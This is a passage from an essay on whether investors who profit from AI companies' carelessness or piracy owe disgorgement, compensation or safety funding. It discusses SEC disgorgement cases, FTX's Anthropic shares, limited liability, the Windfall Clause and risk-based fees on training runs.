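The right comparison depends on whose wrong we mean. If we mean this company's own carelessness, we should imagine that it had been careful while its rivals acted as they did. Goodin and Barry would have a reason to prefer that comparison, because they don't think anyone should owe less for wrongdoing just because others are doing it too. If we instead imagine that the whole industry had been careful, the company's investors owe only $3 million, largely because its rivals' carelessness cancelled out most of the advantage it would have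 gained from its own.

If each company's gain is measured with its rivals' conduct held fixed, the gains add up to more than the companies gained together. Suppose four identical companies are each worth $60 million. Each would be worth $45 million if it alone had taken care, so each company's investors would give up $15 million, or $60 million in total. But if all four had taken care, each would be worth $57 million, so the industry's carelessness added only $12 million to their combined value. Most of each company's gain came at the expense of the others.

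After giving up $15 million, each company's investors would have $45 million left, $12 million less than if nobody had done wrong. Butt says that an innocent beneficiary needn't end up worse off than she would have been without the wrongdoing. If the rivals were also doing wrong, his principle seems to favour comparing the company's gains with what it would have earned if every company had been careful. That comparison seems fair to Gwen, whose pension fund owns a little of everything, but too generous to an investor who urged his company to get ahead by cutting tests.

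AI companies often say that they can't slow down unless their rivals do. In September 2026, for instance, Amodei called for companies to coordinate their pace. The stronger this reason for not slowing down alone, the more a company's shareholders must be gaining from its speed, at least if its rivals carry on as they are. So an investor can't easily argue both that proper care would have ruined her company and that she made nothing from its lack of care.

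### What a court would take

A judge would probably leave both A and B alone, although some of the reasons apply better to stolen goods than to share profits. Someone who buys a car at a normal price after seeing a convincing title certificate may later learn that it was stolen. Goodin and Barry note that some jurisdictions let the original owner recover the car if he sues within a reasonable time, while others let the honest buyer keep it. One reason to protect the buyer is that he may have made plans that depend on the car.

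B is in a stronger position than the car buyer because nobody stole her shares. But the beneficiary principle also requires less of her, since she can keep the shares and give up $3 million, the part of the gain she didn't pay for.

If A has spent the money, she might plead a change of position. For example, if she gave $5 million of her wrongful gain to a hospital before she had any reason to suspect the company, she could argue that she owes only the remaining $7 million. But innocence doesn't always protect people who still have the money. Someone who receives a payment by mistake generally has to return it once she learns of the mistake.

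American law deals with wrongful gains most directly when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, sues someone for breaking securities laws. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed courts in these cases to order disgorgement, which makes defendants give up wrongful gains. The SEC can take only net profits that the violation caused, and the money must be "awarded for victims". Lower courts then disagreed about whether a victim had to have lost money.

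In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously on 4 June 2026 that the SEC can recover a wrongdoer's gains without proving that anyone suffered a financial loss. Ongkaruck Sripetch and his accomplices bought shares in very small companies, promoted them, and sold when the price rose. The SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, and Sripetch objected that it had no evidence investors had lost anything. The Court said that when someone has made a wrongful gain without leaving his victim poorer, judges can either strip him of the gain or let him profit from his misconduct, and that courts have traditionally stripped him of it.

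It cited older cases in which the plaintiff had lost nothing. In 1946, a court in Washington State made a company give up its profits from using someone else's egg-washing machine without permission, although the owner had no use for the machine at the time. In a Kentucky case from 1936, a man had opened a cave to tourists, and about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour couldn't get into the cave from his own property, but the court gave him a third of the profits.

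The cave case suggests another way to divide a mixed gain. The court gave the neighbour a share of the profits that matched his share of the cave, without asking how many tourists would have come to see only the rest of it. If pirated books made up a tenth of an AI model's training data, a court could take a tenth of the profits. This would be much easier than estimating what the company would have been worth without the books, but it could be badly wrong, because the books might have added almost nothing to the model, or the model might have been useless without them.

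After *Sripetch*, someone who has lost nothing can still be a victim for the purposes of disgorgement. This probably doesn't help Joseph, the farmer whom AI has endangered but not yet harmed. The claimants in the older cases showed that someone had interfered with their legal rights, for instance by using their land or machine. Joseph would need a legal right not to be put at risk by the company, and courts generally don't recognize such a right before any harm occurs.

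The Court left open whether the SEC may send the money to the US Treasury when it isn't feasible to pay the victims. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) points out that this matters for insider trading, where identifying the victims is normally impossible. Martin faces the same problem when a fire destroys Harvard's waiting list, and American courts haven't fully resolved it either.

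*Liu* and *Sripetch* are also about taking profits from people who broke the law. A and B have broken no law, and skipping safety tests isn't in itself a securities violation. The closest legal comparison is a relief defendant, a person the SEC doesn't accuse of wrongdoing but who holds the proceeds of someone else's violation and has no legitimate claim to them. A fraudster's wife can be a relief defendant if he gave her $1 million of the proceeds as a gift, but a gardener he paid normal wages from the same money ordinarily can't, because she worked for it.

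A and B are more like the gardener, because A gave up her shares for $50 million and B paid $50 million for hers. The law therefore comes close to the beneficiary principle when an innocent person receives a gift, but it mostly doesn't require people who paid a fair price to give anything up. If A owes $12 million, her obligation is moral, unless legislators create a new rule.

### FTX's Anthropic shares

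One early investment in Anthropic came from misused money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, and its sister firm Alameda Research put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). When FTX collapsed in November 2022, $8 billion was missing from its customers' accounts. HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* reports that Bankman-Fried had spent the missing money on luxury property, political donations and startups, including Anthropic.

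A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Bankman-Fried has argued that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. Kaplan compared him to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins.

The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* lists 24 buyers for the first 29.5 million shares. The largest, ATIC Third International Investment of Abu Dhabi, agreed to pay $500 million for 16.6 million shares. The trading firm Jane Street took 3.3 million for $100 million, and Fidelity's funds took 1.5 million for $50 million. The remaining shares, roughly 15 million, sold for another $452 million, according to iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas*. The total was about $1.34 billion, roughly $836 million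 more than FTX had paid.

Most of the increase in value came later. Minfin reports an estimate that the same shares would have been worth $43.3 billion at the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading. Nearly $42 billion of that went to the buyers and anyone they resold to. Anthropic had split each share into ten in September 2026, so if ATIC kept all its shares, it held 166 million that day, worth about $16.1 billion.

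If customers' money paid for the shares, FTX's $836 million gain came from misusing that money, and it rightly went into the pool for repaying FTX's customers and other creditors. Most customers are due at least 118 per cent of what FTX owed them, but only because the plan values their claims at November 2022 prices. For many people who held cryptocurrency on the exchange, this is still less than their coins would be worth today. Whether they have gained depends on whether the repayment is compared with the dollar value of their accounts when FTX failed or with the coins themselves.

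FTX's managers had sued former insiders and business partners to recover billions of dollars. The defendants included the former owners of a Swiss company for which the managers said Bankman-Fried had massively overpaid. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that these lawsuits became less pressing as cryptocurrency prices and the value of the Anthropic stake rose. Anthropic's success may therefore also have let some of the defendants keep more of FTX's money.

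Anthropic's other early shareholders also benefited if the company couldn't have raised the $500 million elsewhere. But FTX received Anthropic shares in return, and those shares later helped to repay FTX's customers, so it is hard to see what more the other shareholders would owe them.

ATIC's gain depends on the fraud in one sense, because without the fraud there would have been no bankruptcy sale. But this is like meeting a business partner in the bar. The shares went up because Anthropic grew, and they would have gone up just as much if FTX had bought them with its own money. ATIC also paid for its shares, and the money went towards repaying FTX's creditors. It gained from the fraud only if the managers were in such a hurry that they sold too cheaply. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) suggested a month before the first sale that the stake could fetch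 well over $2 billion. But funding rounds after FTX's investment had reduced its stake from about 13.6 to 7.8 per cent of Anthropic, and the estimate may not have allowed for this, so it is weak evidence that the buyers got a bargain.

FTX's wrong was in how it paid for the shares, and it didn't make them more valuable to the next owner. But the carelessness of A's company raised the value of its shares, so B can have a wrongful gain even though she paid the market price. ATIC could have such a gain too. If the pirated books added to Anthropic's value after ATIC bought its shares in 2024, part of ATIC's profit came from the piracy. Any claim to that money would belong to the books' authors, not to FTX's customers.

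## What AI investors would owe: disgorgement, compensation or safety funding

Investor A, whose wrongful gain was $12 million, might accept that she should pay but not know whom to pay, how much or when. The answers depend on which remedy applies.

| Remedy | Main support | Who receives the money | Amount | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement | Goodin and Barry | The victims first, then some public purpose | The whole wrongful gain | As soon as practicable after the holder learns of the wrong |
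| Compensation up to the gain | Butt | The victims | Their unpaid loss or the wrongful gain, whichever is smaller | Once there is a loss that the wrongdoer hasn't made good |
| Compensation beyond the gain | Pasternak, for people who knowingly chose to benefit | The victims | More than the gain, by an unsettled amount | Once there is a loss that the wrongdoer hasn't made good |
| Safety funding | Goodin and Barry, for surplus money only | Researchers, testers or regulators | Whatever the victims aren't due | Before anyone gets hurt |

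Applying these remedies to A is an inference from what the philosophers wrote about bribes, hedges and factories.

### The victims or a common fund

If one careless company has harmed a few clinics, an investor can pay the clinics directly. Deciding whom to pay is harder when several companies have wronged different people. Suppose investors in one company hold $40 million in wrongful gains and its victims lost $40 million, while investors in a second company hold $10 million and its victims lost $60 million. If investors pay only the victims of their own company, the first group of victims recovers all of its losses and the second recovers a sixth. If all the money goes into a fund that pays victims in proportion to their losses, every victim recovers half.

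The fund seems fairer in one way, because victims don't choose which company injures them. But a victim of the first company could complain that she would have recovered everything without the fund, and that money made by endangering her has gone to strangers. The participants in Lindauer and Barry's experiments gave most to the victim of the same wrong but left some for other people, so they might prefer a mixture.

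The choice matters less when there is more money. If investors in the first company held $90 million, they could repay its victims and pass on $50 million, just enough to cover what the second company's victims still lacked. Goodin and Barry would allow this, since one use they suggest for a surplus is saving it for years when victims outnumber beneficiaries.

For historical wrongs with poor records, Goodin suggests that general redistributive taxation might approximate disgorgement tolerably well. An extra tax on profits from AI shares would be better targeted, and nobody would have to work out how much of a price rise came from skipped tests. But it would also tax investors in careful companies, which may have lost customers to careless rivals.

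### Gains that exist only on paper

A has sold her shares, so she can pay now, but Helen still holds hers. Suppose Helen's $39,180 paper gain came from a company that skipped its tests, and a quarter of it, about $9,800, came from skipping them. If she pays that today and the shares later fall back to the $83 she paid for each, she will have made nothing on the shares and lost the $9,800.

Goodin says people can disgorge in kind as well as in cash, so Helen could hand over 80 shares instead. The fund would then bear some of the risk. But if the price fell to $83, her other 920 shares would be worth $76,360, and she would still be $6,640 out of pocket.

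It would be fairer to fix the fraction now and collect the money when Helen sells, so that she never pays out of a gain she didn't receive. If she sells at $83, she owes nothing. If she sells at $103, her profit is $20,000 and she owes $5,000. Someone would have to adjust the fraction if the company later grew for honest reasons.

Rich shareholders can put off selling for decades and borrow against their shares to buy houses, so the debt should also fall due if Helen borrows against the shares, gives them away or dies. She might owe interest too. Goodin and Barry remark in a note that even someone who returns a particular object may owe rent for the time he had it.

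A similar problem arose in American law after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in 2008. Madoff had been paying investors who withdrew money with other investors' deposits. Irving Picard, the trustee in charge of recovering the money, filed about a thousand lawsuits against investors who had taken out more than they put in, and many of them had known nothing about the fraud. He sought the excess for the investors who had lost money. He ignored the profits on Madoff's statements because Madoff had made them up.

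Helen's paper gain is real, since somebody would pay her that price for the shares today. Still, the law sometimes takes cash profits from innocent investors, as in Picard's suits. Taking those profits is easier to justify than taking A's, because they had come directly out of other customers' accounts. A's $50 million came from B, who got the shares in return.

### A disaster that costs more than anyone gained

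An AI disaster could cost far more than investors ever made. If a company's carelessness killed a million people, and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, within the range American regulators use, the total loss would be $10 trillion. If the company still had $118 billion, roughly what Anthropic raised in November from its public offering and private sales, it could pay just over 1 per cent of that. Suppose former shareholders had also made $750 billion by selling in time, and a third of it was wrongful. If they gave up that $250 billion and the company paid its $118 billion, the victims would still be more than $9.6 trillion short.

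The law wouldn't make the shareholders pay even the $250 billion. Under limited liability, they can lose what they put into a company, but its creditors ordinarily can't pursue them for the rest of what it owes. Courts make exceptions, for instance when an owner uses a company as a front for fraud, but these almost never affect someone with a few shares in a listed company.

Limited liability is easiest to defend against people who chose to deal with the company. A bank that lends to an AI company knows the shareholders won't repay the loan and can charge more interest, but Joseph, the farmer, never had a chance to bargain. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in "Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts" (1991) that shareholders should pay for the injuries their companies wrongfully cause, in proportion to their holdings. CNA's December valuation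 of Anthropic implies about 13.3 billion shares. If a company with that many shares owed $10 trillion, someone who held 1,000 of them would owe about $750,000, compared with the $73,850 Tom paid for his.

Tom could fairly object that he bought on the understanding that he could lose no more than his stake. This is a good objection to a bill for $750,000, but a much weaker one to Butt's principle, under which he would keep his stake and lose only the part of his profit that came from a wrong.

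Pasternak's larger duty for people who knowingly chose to benefit is harder to reconcile with limited liability, because it can leave them worse off than if they had never invested. How much it would help depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose a company has paid all it can and its victims still lack $400 billion. Innocent former shareholders hold $150 billion in wrongful gains, and others, who knew what the company was doing, hold $100 billion. If everyone pays only what they gained, the victims are $150 billion short. To close the gap, the knowing investors would have to pay $2.50 for every dollar of wrongful gain, which is severe, though some of them could afford it.

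In the $10 trillion disaster, the investors would have to pay about $97 for every dollar of wrongful gain, and hardly any of them would have the money. It is also doubtful that they would deserve to pay that much. Goodin and Barry mention in a note that equity may favour paying less when the consequences of a wrong vastly exceed its wrongness, and cite the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's essay "Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss". Waldron was writing about people who were themselves careless. An investor who knew that a company was careless, but didn't run it, could argue with more reason for paying less.

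Whoever bought A's stake might also compete with the victims for A's profit. If A sold to B shortly before the disaster, B has lost nearly $50 million and can argue that A's profit came from her money. The company's carelessness has harmed both B and the bereaved families. The families should probably come first, because B chose to risk her money for a profit, while they did not choose to take any risk. But B still has a real complaint, and if A's $12 million goes to the families, she recovers none of it.

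Whatever the investors can't cover would fall on the victims or, as Goodin and Barry would prefer, on the public. $10 trillion is roughly a third of what the US economy produces in a year. Any plan that relies on payment after a disaster this large will leave most of the loss with the victims, which is a good reason to spend money on preventing such a disaster.

### Paying for prevention

In the case of ten bribes and one rejected applicant, Goodin and Barry suggested that some of the surplus could fund stronger anti-corruption measures in Harvard's admissions office. For AI, the closest equivalent would be funding an independent body that tests new models, or research into keeping AI systems under human control.

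Their suggestion doesn't let investors neglect the victims. As long as Nadia is $200,000 short, the shareholders who profited from the skipped tests should pay her before they pay a laboratory. But if a company has wrongly endangered people without yet hurting anyone, there are no losses to compensate, and the whole wrongful gain can fund prevention.

Safety researchers might then seem to be profiting from wrongdoing themselves. Goodin and Barry answer in a note that people who benefit from such schemes don't do so at the victim's expense, and that the money goes to protect others from the same treatment.

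Philosophers have discussed beneficiaries' duty to pay for prevention mostly in connection with climate change. Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, defends the principle that the states that have benefited most from the activities that cause climate change should bear most of the cost of keeping it from becoming dangerous. *Benefiting from Unjust Acts and Benefiting from Injustice* (2017) also describes a duty to bear the costs of cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway, though it finds a common fault in earlier versions of this duty. In *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, Christian Barry and Robert Kirby reply to the principle's critics and conclude that it is worth developing further, but that some versions are unsuitable for sharing out climate costs.

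Simon Caney, a political theorist, gives benefit a smaller role. In "Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged" (2010), he argues that the wealthy should pay costs that the polluters can't, and should pay more if their wealth came about unjustly. On this view, if Tom and the baker are equally wealthy, both should contribute to AI safety, but Tom should contribute more if part of his money came from a company's wrongdoing. This approach is promising for AI because nobody has to calculate Tom's wrongful gain exactly. It is also much easier for Tom to accept, since he isn't the only one who has to pay. But because Caney bases the duty on ability to pay, a shareholder who made a small wrongful gain and has little else might owe nothing.

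Caney objected that present-day people would never have been born without industrialization, so it is odd to say that past emissions made them better off. That problem doesn't arise for AI shareholders, because almost all of them were alive long before they bought their shares.

Holly Lawford-Smith's "Benefiting from Failures to Address Climate Change" is about benefiting when others fail to act. Barry and Wiens count it among the arguments that beneficiaries can owe remedies to victims. Shareholders who gain because a company didn't run its tests also benefit from a failure to act.

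But climate change is an easier case for prevention. Emissions already cause harm, and we know how to reduce them. A state that closes a coal plant can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide it has kept out of the air. Someone who gives $1 million to AI safety research can't estimate how much safer the donation has made anyone, and the research may fail.

Scholars of climate change also disagree about whether courts could collect the money. In another paper, Page distinguishes two kinds of unjust enrichment and finds that neither offers a plausible legal basis for recovering climate gains. He thinks that one, wrongful enrichment, still supports a strong moral duty to give up profits from exploiting the atmosphere. Gilboa, Kaplan and Sarel (2024) are more hopeful. In *Climate Change as Unjust Enrichment*, they propose a narrow form of liability that courts could use alongside existing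 rules without overburdening defendants. A claim against AI investors would be harder to win than these climate claims, because the investors wouldn't have created the danger themselves.

### Whether safety money can settle the debt

If Frank owes Joan £1,000, he can't settle the debt by giving £1,000 to a school. Nadia can likewise object if shareholders who owe her money give it to a laboratory. It is up to her whether to accept something else.

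Joseph's position is different because he hasn't lost anything. His complaint is that a company is endangering him, and research that reduces the danger gives him part of what he is asking for. No one could get consent from everyone exposed, so requiring it would rule out paying for prevention at all. But the investor shouldn't choose alone what to fund. Joseph might prefer a regulator that can stop a dangerous project to another research grant, and an investor who wants the project to continue has a reason to choose the grant.

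The spending may also make the investor richer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of research on AI safety and then helped to make chatbots popular products. If Stefan spends $1 million on similar research and his shares rise by $300,000 as a result, he has really given up only $700,000. To give up $1 million on those terms, he would have to spend about $1.43 million:

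$1 million ÷ (1 − 0.30) = $1.43 million

Goodin and Barry's answer about safety researchers won't help the investor, because he would be keeping part of the gain he was supposed to give up. It would be simpler for him to pay for independent testing, which might reveal something that lowers the share price.

The most serious worry is that investors could treat payment as permission to continue. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents often collected their children late. After six of the centres introduced a small fine, late pick-ups there roughly doubled, and they stayed high even after the centres dropped the fine. The parents apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy. An investor who gives a tenth of his profit to safety research might similarly feel free to keep backing a company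 that skips its tests.

This doesn't show that he should keep the tenth. His payment covers a gain he has already made, but not the next one. If he keeps the shares knowing that the tests are still being skipped, he becomes a voluntary beneficiary of whatever follows.

### A promise to donate windfall profits

A company could promise money before it has made any. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit themselves early to donating much of any extremely large profits. A company would pay nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's output, 1 per cent on profits between that level and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on the next part, up to 10 per cent of output, and 50 per cent on anything above that. In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars:

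| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2.412 trillion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Remaining $2.32 trillion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total: $5 trillion | | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10 per cent of its profit. The world now produces very roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would pay nothing until its annual profit passed about $120 billion. Its shareholders could gain hundreds of billions of dollars long before that, because share prices rise when investors expect profits.

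O'Keefe and colleagues call the payment a donation, although it would become a legal debt once the company had signed. They want to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to keep wealth from becoming concentrated among a few people. They don't argue that the company has wronged anyone, but they observe that if a few companies ended up with the profits, humanity would have borne the risks along the way. That sounds more like a reason why the company would owe something than a reason for generosity.

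"The Windfall Clause" accepts that taxes might be better overall, but argues that it is easier to persuade a few companies than a majority of voters. A windfall clause could also send money abroad, which would matter to Joseph because his government can't easily tax an American company's profits.

Directors have to act in the company's interests, so it isn't clear that they may promise away $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge such decisions by what was likely when the directors made them. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay for the head of a small company and later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. If the company had only a 1 per cent chance of reaching windfall profits, the promise would be cheap when it was made. This argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now for a company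 that investors already value at more than $1 trillion.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give a selfish reason to sign. They adapt an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which companies race to build a very powerful AI system. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0, which guarantees a disaster if it wins, and 1, which rules one out. Safety slows a company down, so each is tempted to cut it. How far the leader cuts depends on its lead in ability over the next company and on what the model calls enmity, which is how bad a company thinks it is for a rival to win, compared with a disaster. If every company knows the others' abilities, the winner's safety is:

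lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Now suppose all the companies have agreed that the winner will donate half its prize to causes they care about, and that each values a donated dollar at 80 cents. Losing matters less, because the loser also cares about those causes. Enmity in effect falls to:

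0.8 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.44

The winner's safety rises to 0.45, and the chance of disaster falls to 55 per cent. Both the winner and the losers can expect to do better than they would without the agreement. If they had promised about 79 per cent of the prize, the winner would choose complete safety.

Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, and that they would rarely want to withdraw after learning how strong their rivals are. The promise would bind only if every competitor signed, so that no company would wait for others to go first. But the result depends on how much the companies promise. If they gave 10 per cent, about what the company in the 2060 example would pay, the chance of disaster in this illustration would fall only from 75 to 73 per cent.

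The promise works by changing what companies do during the race, so Tom can't achieve anything similar by donating half his profit after he has sold. Also, the companies in the model sign out of self-interest, so their payments aren't a debt for past wrongs.

### A fee for every training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, starts from the problem that a company facing a $10 trillion bill can't pay it, making it "judgment-proof" in legal terms. The threat of a larger bill won't make the company more careful, because it would go bankrupt either way. Trout therefore wants governments to act as insurer and charge developers before anything goes wrong. Developers would have to pay a risk-based fee for each training run of a model above a certain size.

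If a project had a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $200 billion. If better precautions cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, the fee would fall to $20 billion, so the company would have a strong reason to take them. But American nuclear operators paid indemnity fees based on the maximum power of each plant, and Trout points out that they couldn't lower those fees by running the plant more carefully.

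The fee depends on an estimate of the risk, and the developers, who know most about that risk, want a low fee. Trout proposes surveying independent experts and developers together, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and earns more if their answer is more common than people predicted. The government could also exclude a developer's estimate when setting that developer's fee. It is uncertain how well this would work for events that have never happened, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

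The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the usual formula, the government adds nothing if one developer gives $4 million, but adds $12 million if four developers give $1 million each. A project that helps only one company's product would therefore get little public money. This partly answers the worry that investors would fund research to raise the value of their own shares.

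Developers must pay the fee, so it isn't a gift, but it depends on the risks they take rather than on any wrongful gains. A developer that loses money would still pay if it took large risks, while a very profitable one that took small risks would pay little. Shareholders would bear some of the cost through lower profits, but anyone who had already sold their shares would pay nothing. Paying the fee openly licenses developers to continue, as paying for accidents does under Keating's principle. Trout concedes in a note that governments would also be judgment-proof in an existential catastrophe, so the fee could address that risk only by preventing it.

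### What the owners have pledged

Some owners of AI companies have already promised to give away large sums. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake worth about $130 billion and would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against risks from AI. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. If each of the seven kept shares worth $18 billion after the offering, their pledges would come to about $100 billion.

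These sums may be larger than any wrongful gain, but neither pledge is disgorgement. Amodei argues in his essay that wealthy people are obliged to help with the economic upheaval AI may bring. That obligation is much closer to the assistance principle than to the beneficiary principle, and it would apply equally to someone who had made the same fortune selling shoes. The foundation is a charity choosing which projects to fund. Neither the founders nor the foundation could claim to be innocent beneficiaries in any case, because the founders run Anthropic and the foundation controls OpenAI.

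Tallinn is a better example of an outside investor. He reported that his donations in 2023 had funded $44 million in grants, well above the $23.8 million minimum he had committed to for the year. He had set that minimum at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. It therefore depended on the price of ether, not on the value of his Anthropic shares or on Anthropic's conduct.

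A generous pledge can still leave a particular victim unpaid. If a donor has given $14 billion to medical research and Nadia asks him for the $10,000 he made from the skipped tests, he can't reply that he has already given enough. He can choose who receives a gift, but if he owes her the $10,000, his donations to others don't settle that debt.
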